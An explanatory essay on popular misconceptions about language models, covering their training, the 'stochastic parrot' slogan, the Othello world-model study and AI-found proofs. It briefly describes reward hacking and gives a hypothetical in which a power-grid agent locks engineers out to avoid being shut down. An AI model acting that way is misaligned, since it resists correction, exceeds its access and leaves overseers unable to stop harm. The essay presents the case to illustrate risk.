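# Public misconceptions about AI reasoning and experience, and their effect on how people understand AI risk

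## What language models are and what is being denied about them

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. Developers train it on large amounts of text, and often on images and sound too. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Language models are the core of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the chatbots that most people have in mind when they talk about AI. A popular view, which we will call the deflationary claim, is that these chatbots only imitate text by guessing the next word, so they do not reason or understand, and they have no contact with the world. This claim combines several statements, and knowing how developers build these systems makes it clear that some can be true while others are false.

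### Pretraining

In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token. If the training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris," the network receives everything before the last word and returns a probability for each token in its vocabulary. (GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.) The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If "Paris" got a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7. If it got 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The program slightly adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, then repeats the process with more text.

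Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1})$$

Here x is the text and s₁ to sₙ are its tokens. Minimizing the penalties means making the training text as probable as possible under this formula. To write something new, the model computes the probability of each possible next token, a separate rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the input. Designers can choose a rule that always picks the most likely token or one that sometimes picks less likely ones, so the same model can sound bland in one product and inventive in another.

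Commercial developers publish little about their training data. The best public record of the training process is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents every stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, then on another 100 billion tokens with extra mathematics, programming and question-and-answer material. Researchers call the result a base model.

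### Later training

Before selling a base model as a chatbot, developers train it further, usually in several steps, and each step changes the same weights that pretraining set.

The model first learns from examples of the behaviour its developers want, each consisting of an instruction or a problem followed by a good response. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.3 million such examples for the Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights, all of them step-by-step solutions written by two other AI models.

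The next stage of training uses ratings of responses. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) popularized a version in which people ranked several responses to the same request, a second network learned to predict which response they would prefer, and the language model was trained to produce responses that the second network scored highly. Olmo 3 used a simpler variant, training its 7-billion-weight model on about 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

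The last step departs furthest from imitation. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a program grades the model's work. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the two standard cases: the program compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or it runs the code that the model wrote. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) states the goal formally:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

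The model, π with weights θ, receives a problem x from a collection D and writes y, which may include pages of working before the final answer. The grader returns a reward r, and training adjusts the weights to make the average reward as high as possible. The formula contains no target text, so although the model still produces one token at a time, it is no longer trained to match what a person wrote. If the right answer is 204, an attempt that ends in 204 earns the reward whatever working came before it, and training makes similar attempts more probable.

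*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this kind of training as the method of choice for drawing out reasoning abilities. Developers now also use it for tasks that a program can only partly check, with a grader that applies a written list of criteria. A model can learn to score well without doing what its developers wanted, because an automatic check may not measure everything they care about. Researchers call this reward hacking.

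The scores of the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, show roughly what each step contributes. AIME is a difficult mathematics contest for secondary-school students, IFBench measures how precisely a model follows instructions, and PopQA tests factual knowledge.

| Test | After examples | After preference pairs | After reinforcement learning | After 21 more days of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
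| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

Mathematics and instruction-following improved a good deal, while recall of facts ended slightly lower than it began. That fits the usual view that a model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining and later learns how to use it. In 2022, OpenAI described later training as a way to "unlock" abilities the model already had, reasoning that the procedure used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data of pretraining. That share has probably grown. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 9 of their 56 days on later training, not counting the 21 extra days in the table, though days on a shared cluster are a rough measure of computing.

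### What happens without later training

A model that never had any later training behaves quite unlike a chatbot. Kelsey Piper (2026), in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, installed the base version of GPT-2 on a laptop and typed in "who was the president in 1880". Instead of answering, GPT-2 continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year", then wrote that this unnamed person was elected to Congress in 1887. All of that is invented. The president in 1880 was Rutherford B. Hayes, who served a full term. In GPT-2's training text, a fragment like Piper's is probably followed more often by further description than by a name, so GPT-2 produced further description.

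Piper then added the words "answer in iambic pentameter". GPT-2 treated them as more text to continue and drifted into a story about a Mrs. Taylor and a letter from 1881. A current chatbot, given a similar request, attempted the task and produced a poem that named Hayes. The poem was not good. Claude, asked for a critique, found clichés and a first line that does not scan.

Piper concludes from this that almost all the intelligent behaviour of today's AI comes from the work done after pretraining. The demonstration doesn't support so strong a conclusion. GPT-2 lacks later training, but it is also tiny by present standards, as Piper concedes, and contains very little factual knowledge. When Radford and colleagues first showed the largest GPT-2 some sample questions with answers to make the format clear, it answered only 4.1 percent of factual questions correctly. The smallest version got no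 more than 1 percent right. Some of the nonsense about 1880 is therefore due to GPT-2's lack of factual knowledge.

A cleaner comparison uses the same underlying model with and without further training. OpenAI asked GPT-3, which was about a hundred times the size of the largest GPT-2, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 replied with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was guessing at a pattern, as if the request were "text on a random webpage". A version of GPT-3 with further training explained that people went to the moon and sent back pictures. Raters even preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

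Later training gets a model to answer questions instead of just continuing text, but most of what the answers contain comes from earlier training. Before any of the later steps, the Olmo 3 base model scored 75.3 out of 100 on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, although the question-and-answer material in its second batch of training text probably helped.

### Deployed systems and agents

People who chat with an AI use a deployed system, which combines the trained model with standing instructions from the company, filters, tools such as web search, and some form of memory. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues that much confusion comes from failing to distinguish the model from the system. For instance, a model's weights do not change while people chat with it. If a chatbot recalls a user's name from last week, it is because the product stored a note and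 added it to the model's input.

Tools can change a system's abilities without changing the model. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

Some deployed systems can take actions. The software around the model carries out part of the model's output as a command, then feeds the result back in as input for the next output. A system that works through many steps this way is called an agent. While writing the article about GPT-2, Piper was also using an agent, Claude Code, to modify a video game. When the game crashed, Piper told the agent that a screenshot of the error was somewhere on the desktop. The agent found the newest screenshot, read the error message, traced the fault and fixed the code. The model produced every one of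 those steps as predicted tokens, but whether "predicting tokens" is a good description of what the agent did is a separate question.

### Four claims in one

Tyler Austin Harper, a writer at *The Atlantic* whom Piper criticises, has written that language models produce text "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses". He is making at least two of the four claims in the full deflationary position: that models work by making statistically informed guesses, and that this rules out thinking.

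1. AI only predicts words. This concerns how the models train and operate, and it is the idea behind the nickname "stochastic parrot".
2. AI does not reason. To reason, in the sense that matters here, is to reach a conclusion through intermediate steps on which the conclusion depends, whether or not the process resembles human thought. The claim is thus open to testing, and it has to reckon with AI systems that have found new mathematics.
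3. AI does not understand. Lin separates functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information correctly across different tasks, from the embodied, experienced understanding that people have. A denial of one is not a denial of the other.
4. AI has no contact with the world. The technical term is grounding: the connection between words, or a model's internal representations of them, and the things they are about. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li presses a related point. Manipulating objects and reasoning about physical space, Li argues in an essay that The Decoder reported on, are things that text alone cannot capture.

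The list does not include consciousness, or felt experience. People often confuse it with the fourth claim, but the two are separate. A thermostat, for example, is in contact with the temperature of a room, but hardly anyone thinks it feels warmth.

A person can accept any of the four claims and reject another. For example, someone may grant that a model reasons through an algebra proof, which needs no contact with anything physical, and still hold that its words about rain or bread aren't connected to anything in the world. Lin accepts the first claim as a description of the mechanism but rejects the third, at least for functional understanding within limited domains. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander likewise accepts that prediction shaped these systems but denies that this settles whether they think.

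Philosophers divide the question in a similar way. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses "deflationism" for the view that it is always a mistake to credit language models with mental states, and observes that few writers hold this view about every mental state. Most argue about one capacity, such as grasping the meaning of words. The paper argues that ordinary talk of what a chatbot knows or believes can be acceptable, because knowledge and belief need not require much, but that talk of its conscious experience calls for much more caution.

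### When a belief is a misconception

A belief counts as a misconception only if it makes a factual claim that evidence contradicts. Disagreeing with a researcher is not enough. One misconception is that chatbots have never trained on anything except predicting text from the internet, which the published record of Olmo 3 contradicts. The belief that an AI can only repeat sentences it has stored would also count, as would an error in the other direction, the belief that a chatbot's weights change with every conversation.

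"Machines cannot really think" is harder to classify. Someone who says it may mean that AI will fail at problems that require several dependent steps, which can be tested. Someone else may mean that thinking, by definition, requires consciousness. That is a choice about how to use a word, not an error about AI, and no test score bears on it. Piper is impatient with the second speaker, and reasonably so, because if the real argument is that AI lacks consciousness, facts about token prediction add nothing to it. But a weak argument doesn't make its conclusion a misconception, and since the evidence about consciousness is unsettled, neither side holds one.

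Lin uses a somewhat different standard, under which a claim is a misconception when it blurs one of the basic distinctions, such as that between a model's training and the finished product, and so invites a false conclusion. This standard usefully covers true sentences that mislead. "It predicts the next token" is true of the model inside Claude Code, but a listener may wrongly infer that Claude Code could not have found and fixed the fault in Piper's game. Because the error is in the inference, it is better to ask people what they expect AI to be able to do than to mark them down for repeating a slogan.

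### What "AI risk" means

AI already causes many kinds of harm, from invented legal citations to bad medical advice. From here on, "AI risk" means only the chance of severe harm from AI more capable than today's, including the possibility that people lose control of it.

In an imaginary case, a power company puts an agent in charge of a regional grid after training that rewarded it for every hour without an interruption. Engineers notice that it is making dangerous decisions and move to switch it off. Switching it off would interrupt service and lower its score, so the agent revokes the engineers' passwords before they can act. This is an example of reward hacking. The agent has to work out several steps ahead what the engineers are about to do, but it doesn't need to be angry, want to live, or feel anything at all.

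## The claim that AI only predicts the next word

People often respond to stories like the one about the power grid by saying that a program that only predicts the next word could never plan to lock anyone out. They often shorten this to a slogan, calling AI a "stochastic parrot", autocomplete, or "a blurry JPEG of the web". Lin calls such slogans folk theories, meaning informal explanations of how a technology works that guide what people expect of it. Several of them began as much narrower arguments.

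### Where the slogans come from

The phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance) comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper about whether language models were getting too big. Most of the paper is about problems such as the energy that training uses and the biases in unchecked text. GPT-2's training text, for instance, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men.

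The parrot comparison appears late in the paper, in a passage about readers. When people read something, they picture who wrote it and what that person knows and wants, and they use this picture to make sense of the words. Bender and colleagues argue that people do the same with a language model's output, although nobody meant anything by it, so they supply the meaning themselves. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how these tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

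*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warns about what happens when readers trust fluent machine-generated text. In one of its examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. A translation can read smoothly and still be wrong, and no person is accountable for its words. In *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the paper's passage on stochastic parrots, Eryk Salvaggio (2026), an artist who writes about AI, takes the term to mean a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability. The part about accountability would hold however capable the system became, but the sentence that became famous describes how the model works.

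Calling a chatbot "autocomplete" compares it to the phone feature that suggests the next word. The comparison has no single author. Emily Bender, the linguist who is first author of the parrot paper, has used it too. Her 2025 book with Alex Hanna calls language models "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete", according to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

The comparison fits an older technology better. Early speech recognisers and translation programs used n-gram models, which count how often each word follows each short run of words, usually five or fewer. If the unfinished sentence is "The keys that my grandmother kept in the hall", a model that uses only the last four words has "kept in the hall" as its input, which doesn't indicate that the next word should be "are" and not "is". The network inside a chatbot processes the whole sentence, and often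 many pages before it, and contains no table of counts.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the parrot definition describes an older kind of model and was already wrong about GPT-2. This is a little unfair, because Bender and colleagues contrast n-gram models with the newer networks and grant that the newer ones produce text that seems coherent over whole paragraphs. They thought a system could get much better at predicting text without getting any closer to understanding it.

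The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang supplied the third slogan in a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. The JPEG format shrinks image files by discarding detail, and the software that displays the image fills the gaps with plausible guesses. Chiang compares a chatbot's invented facts to the resulting blur. The analogy is a fair description of how a model stores information. Lin also describes the information in a model's weights as a lossy compression of its training text. The compression could hardly be lossless, since the smaller Olmo 3 model has 7 billion weights and the training text ran to trillions of tokens.

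Chiang also noticed that the best way to compress a file containing a million sums is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store those. He doubted that the models of the time had done so. Still, if rules compress better than examples, training that rewards good prediction might sometimes produce rules, which counts against using the analogy to dismiss language models. Researchers can check whether a model has learned such rules.

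### What the authors say now

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell", published *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* in 2026. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Mitchell distinguishes language models from AI systems and says that the systems are not stochastic parrots. This makes the phrase a poor fit for many of the arguments where people now use it, because people who call ChatGPT a parrot usually mean the whole product, not just its language model.

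Mitchell also explains that people associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that a fluent model is intelligent, "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name". This is an error because a fluent model could be quite stupid, but pointing it out doesn't settle whether the model is intelligent. The LessWrong essay similarly objects that the claim that models do not reason has to be judged on its own merits.

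A reader's comment on the essay quotes one of the paper's authors explaining the two words more literally. "Stochastic" refers to the chance in both training and text generation, and "parrot" means that models reuse small spans of text where these make a probable continuation. The author adds that language models are "not designed for verbatim playback of text". So the phrase, as one of its inventors explains it, doesn't support the belief that AI can only repeat stored sentences.

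Bender published a follow-up the same year, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, Bender says the phrase "stochastic parrots" is meant to make people see that the systems do not understand. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also objects to the term "AI" because it lumps together programs that predict protein shapes, match faces, play Go and generate text. Bender argues that these are separate, purpose-built systems and that the shared name creates the illusion of one flexible learner.

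If the term "AI" includes face-matching programs, the claim that "AI only predicts the next word" is false, because those programs don't predict words. The description of AI systems as purpose-built fits current language models less well, since a single model can translate, criticise a poem and repair a video game.

The authors also disagree about how capable the technology is. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* contrasts Bender and Hanna's book with a 2025 paper in which Mitchell and others advise against building autonomous agents for safety reasons and assume that the models can do far more than parrot. *On Flocks*, a post on Salvaggio's blog, steps back from the parrot metaphor for agents and proposes "stochastic flocks" instead.

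### The argument in steps

Behind the slogans there is usually an argument like this one:

1. Developers train language models to predict the next token.
2. Whatever learns to predict the next token learns only surface patterns of text.
3. Language models therefore have only surface patterns.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes "surface patterns" as a long list of correlations that does not reflect the process that produced the text. A model with only surface patterns might encode that "checkmate" tends to come near the end of a chess report but have no record of where the pieces are.

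The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* supports the premise about surface patterns in two ways. It cites experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from test questions and found that the models of the day had been relying on them. It also argues more generally that languages pair forms with meanings, and that models have no access to the meanings because training text contains only the forms.

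The experiments tested particular models, such as Google's BERT from 2018, so they cannot show what every system that learns by prediction must be like. The general argument, best known from a thought experiment about an octopus, is meant to apply to any system that learns from text alone. But a single counterexample would disprove a claim about everything that learns to predict.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

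In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, one using black and the other white. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so whether a move is legal depends on all the moves before it.

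Li and colleagues wrote out Othello games as lists of squares and trained a small network, similar in design to GPT-2, to predict the next entry. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which already hold discs when a game begins. The lists didn't include the discs' colours or the rules of the game. The network started with random weights, so it had no information about the board, not even that C4 is next to B4. One version learned from about 140,000 games between human players, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves.

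When the network trained on random games was given the beginning of a game that was not in its training data, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained it again without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. On games missing from its training, it still chose an illegal move just 0.02 percent of the time.

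This shows that the network can play by the rules, but not how it does so. It might rely on many small correlations between moves, or it might contain something that works like a board.

To find out, the researchers used probes. As the network processes a list of moves, each of its eight layers produces 512 numbers, called activations. A probe is a second, much smaller program that learns to classify a square as empty, black or white from those numbers. If it also succeeds on positions it wasn't trained on, the activations must contain information about the board. But the probe might be reconstructing the board itself from traces of the move list. To check for this, Li and colleagues ran the same probes on a network with random weights, which also passes on such traces.

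| Network | Top choice illegal | Squares wrong, linear probe | Squares wrong, two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on human games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The figures for each probe are from the layer where it did best. The linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, did slightly better on the trained networks than on the random one. The two-layer probe got more than 98 percent of squares right on the network trained on 20 million games. On the random network it did hardly better than the linear probe, so the probe alone cannot explain its accuracy on the trained network.

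Information about the board could still be present in the activations without affecting the network's moves. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the information. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a penalty. Here the researchers kept all the weights fixed and adjusted the activations, until the probe reported a different board:

$$x' \leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

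In this formula, x is the activations, B′ is the board the researchers want the probe to output, and the penalty 𝓛 measures how far the probe's output p(x) is from B′. Each step moves the activations a small distance, set by α, in the direction that reduces the penalty. In one case, they changed the disc at E6 from white to black. They repeated the change across five layers, because later layers would otherwise restore information about the original board. The network then finished its computation, and the researchers compared its top predicted moves with the moves legal on the altered board.

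They did this for 1,000 positions, counting the illegal moves among the network's top choices and the legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, and the network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with a baseline of 2.59. The second result is the stronger evidence that the network's moves depended on its internal record of the board, because no game in the training data could have contained the right continuation for an impossible position.

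*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that a linear probe does work on the same network if it looks for "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. Those labels are a better fit because the network predicts moves for each side in turn. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board and that their learned features were very similar.

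The board is in a sense a pattern in the lists of moves, since a simple program could compute it from them. One could therefore object that the network has learned only patterns. But if "pattern" includes the hidden state of the game that produced the text, saying that a model has learned only patterns does not rule much out. Salvaggio has a better defence of the 2021 paper, which states that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". Salvaggio would accept that a language model has a model of its own closed world but deny that this model reflects the state of ours. This defence replaces the claim about surface patterns with a claim about grounding.

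Li and colleagues left open whether models of ordinary language form similar records of more complicated things. Othello has only a few exact rules, and 20 million games contain many examples of them. The network trained on human games had far fewer examples, and the probe made more than five times as many errors on it.

Krishnan, in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, warns that a system can learn the wrong rules from its data. Krishnan's example is self-driving cars, whose developers have had to fix one unusual case after another. The Othello experiment refutes the general premise about surface patterns, but people still have to test whether a chatbot has an accurate picture of each subject, such as tax law or plumbing.

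### Searching for answers, one token at a time

The claim that developers train language models only to predict the next token was true of GPT-3 in 2020. Developers still train models this way during pretraining and on example responses, but they also use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argues that current systems search for answers. That description fits both reinforcement learning, which favours attempts that succeed, and the finished models, which can write pages of working in which they try an approach, find a mistake and start again. *Reasoning models solution paths and the strange new value of ideas* argues that, in the material models learn from, the path of attempts and corrections that led to a program or essay is often scarcer than the finished work. It calls the line about predicting the next token "technically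 true and sociologically incomplete".

Sometimes the search is literal. Lin gives the example of AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes solutions to a mathematical problem, a program scores them, and the better ones become the starting point for further proposals. In work from 2025, mathematicians applied it to 67 problems, and it rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. Lin notes that this method works best when there are explicit criteria for scoring an answer.

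Models still produce all of this one token at a time, which is the natural reply to Adler. This remains true after every stage of training, and Lin, who rejects the autocomplete slogan, accepts that even when a model controls an agent, "each model call still consists of next-token prediction". But this describes only the form of the output, and almost any process could produce output in that form.

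There is a mathematical reason for that. Pretraining uses a formula that writes the probability of a text as a product of next-token probabilities, and the formula holds for any source of text at all. Each factor is a ratio:

$$p(s_i\mid s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1})=\frac{P(\text{the text begins } s_1,\ldots,s_i)}{P(\text{the text begins } s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1})}$$

A mathematician typing the answer to an exam question has some probability of typing each possible answer. If the answers beginning with "The limit is" have a total probability of 0.4, and those beginning with "The limit is zero" have a total of 0.3, then the probability that "zero" comes next after "The limit is" is 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 0.75. An observer could accurately describe everything the mathematician types in this way, but the description would not show whether the mathematician had worked out the answer, remembered it or guessed.

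A language model actually computes these probabilities at each step, whereas for the mathematician they are only an observer's summary. But that does not explain how the model arrives at them. For example, the Othello network with random weights and the one trained on 20 million games are both next-token predictors that output a probability for each of 60 squares. Yet the trained network almost never chooses an illegal move, while the random one nearly always does.

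After reinforcement learning, even the word "prediction" is misleading. In pretraining, a probability of 0.9 for "Paris" is an estimate of how an existing text continues. Once a model has learned from rewards, a high probability may instead mean that similar choices led to success. Researchers call a rule for choosing what to do next a policy, which is why the formula for reinforcement learning uses π. The agent in the power-grid example could revoke the engineers' passwords by producing one token after another.

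A standard language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces, so a long calculation may not fit into the single step before an answer. The model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, which spreads the calculation over many tokens.

### Lin's four distinctions

Lin thinks the slogans go wrong because each takes something true about language models and confuses it with something else. The proposed remedy is to keep four distinctions in mind:

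- **Pretraining and deployed systems.** How a model first learned does not determine what a product built around it can do. The autocomplete slogan confuses the two.
- **What a model has learned and what it happens to write.** A model learns a range of possible continuations, common and rare. If a chatbot's prose is bland, that usually reflects the company's settings and later training, yet people conclude that AI can only produce "the average of the internet".
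- **Three kinds of memory.** Some information is in the weights, some is in the current input, and some is in files or databases outside the model. Confusing them leads people to think that a chatbot looks up stored copies of its training text or learns from every chat.
- **Competence and agency.** Doing a task well is one thing, and having beliefs or intentions is another. People who ignore the difference may treat a capable chatbot as a person, or deny its abilities because it isn't one.

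Lin grants that the autocomplete slogan describes the mechanism correctly, but argues that it doesn't fully explain what the systems can do. Lin argues that anyone describing an AI's abilities should specify the whole system, including its tools and the rule that picks each token, and should ask how its behaviour changes when the same model gets different tools. On FreshQA, a test of factual questions, GPT-4's accuracy rose by 32.6 to 49 percent when it received search results along with the questions.

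Results also depend on how people work with a model. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial, doctors and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then combined the two assessments. Those doctors reached 82 to 85 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for doctors using conventional resources.

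This is good advice for judging products, but it is too weak as a reply to the slogan. A critic could accept the distinction between the model and the system around it and still maintain that the model itself has only surface patterns. The Othello network is evidence against that view, because it formed a record of the board without tools, search results or later training.

Lin also applies the distinctions to scientific publishers' rules for authors. The Association for Psychological Science warns that language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". The warning is literally true, since models sometimes invent citations. But Lin objects that it encourages readers to think the models only generate text, when a product may also search the literature and check its claims. Lin wants editors to ask which prompts and tools an author used, and how the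 author checked the result against primary sources.

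## Whether present AI systems reason

People who argue about whether AI reasons are often asking different questions. If a student hands in a correct solution to a hard geometry problem, one teacher might wonder whether the student had seen the problem before. Another might suspect that the student copied the answer from a neighbour and filled in the working afterwards. A psychologist may instead want to know whether the student pictured the triangle or just manipulated equations.

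We can ask the same things about AI:

- Can it solve new problems that take several steps?
- Do its answers depend on intermediate steps, either inside the network or in the text it writes before answering?
- Does it reason in the way people do?

By the earlier definition, a system reasons if the answer to just one question, the one about intermediate steps, is yes. Success on new problems is still good indirect evidence of reasoning, because it is hard to see how a system could produce a long, correct proof that nobody had written before unless the earlier steps constrained the later ones.

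### Open problems in mathematics

An unsolved problem is a good test because its solution can't be in the training text. In mathematics, software can also check the result. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way, as a rotation moves the points of a globe. An invariant subspace is a line, plane or larger flat piece of the space that the operator maps into itself, such as the line through the globe's axis. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear operator maps some line into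 itself, which lets mathematicians break complicated operators into simpler parts. The problem asks whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions, specifically whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with well-behaved lengths and angles) has a closed invariant subspace other than the single point zero and the whole space.

An internal Claude model answered the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing an operator on a Hilbert space that has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, and the release includes a 3,753-line Lean version. Go Check Yourself's independent check, *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), rebuilt the Lean proof from its source files, and three separate checking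 programs accepted it. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, which matters because Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found such operators on a broader class of spaces in the 1980s. As a control, the auditors deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the theorem false, and Lean rejected the proof. Two preprints from 2023, one of them by Enflo, had reached the opposite answer for Hilbert spaces, so the model could not simply have followed the recent literature.

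The other example is of more practical interest. Linear programming means finding the best value of some quantity, such as a bakery's profit, when all the limits are simple sums, such as the flour and oven time that each loaf and cake uses. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains what was open. Mathematicians already had a method, the ellipsoid method, whose running time is at most a polynomial in three numbers:

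$$\text{time}\le \mathrm{poly}(n,d,L)$$

Here n is the number of limits, d is the number of quantities to choose, and L is the number of bits needed to write down the data. Because of L, a bakery that records its flour to the milligram may need more arithmetic steps than one that rounds to the kilogram, even if both have the same number of limits and quantities. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of steps depends only on n and d. Researchers had looked for such an algorithm for decades, and on November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a paper by one of its models that gives one.

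The same release included a disproof of a related conjecture about shapes with flat sides. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether the number of faces minus the number of dimensions is always enough edges to get from any corner to any other. It is for a cube, which has six faces and three dimensions, and whose opposite corners are three edges apart. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that needs about 5 percent more, so attention moved to whether some polynomial in the two numbers would always be enough. OpenAI's model proved that none is. The textbook form of the simplex method, a popular way to solve linear programs, walks along the edges, so the proof rules out a polynomial running time for it. Huiberts expects little practical effect, partly because real software doesn't follow the textbook.

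Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) treats both results as settled. In 2010, Kalai led an online collaboration that tried to prove or disprove the conjecture. Huiberts accepted the disproof without reading it because it comes with a Lean certificate. The human contribution is less clear. Hamza Faisal notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (2026) that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do, how much computing time the model used, or how much researchers steered it.

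OpenAI disclosed more about an earlier batch of results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). According to a statement quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the solutions using tokens that would have cost roughly $2,000. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model translated each one into Lean. Simon Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not report how many other problems it had spent similar sums on without success. That number would matter a lot for estimating how reliable the model is, but it matters less for whether the model can solve new problems at all, because failures on other problems don't invalidate a correct proof.

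### How much a checked proof establishes

Bill Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about someone translating a theorem into Lean incorrectly, in which case Lean may verify a proof of something else. The auditors of the invariant subspace proof read the formal statement for this reason. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, but that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have not held up. Many results still lack a certificate, and Lance Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, passes on OpenAI's warning that some of its unformalized results "could have issues".

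A sceptic can accept the proofs and still suspect that the models only search very fast. Computers have done that kind of mathematics for decades, and nobody says that they reason. One of OpenAI's results lets us test this suspicion. The problem is to colour every point of an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Seven colours are enough, and in 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that four are too few by finding a network of 1,581 points that cannot be coloured with four. An OpenAI model proved in 2026 that five are too few as well. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, Gasarch (2026) admits to assuming at first that the model had searched for a bigger network. It had done something else:

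1. If a valid colouring with five colours exists, then so does one of a more orderly kind, which mathematicians call weakly measurable.
2. No weakly measurable colouring with five colours exists.
3. Therefore no valid colouring with five colours exists.

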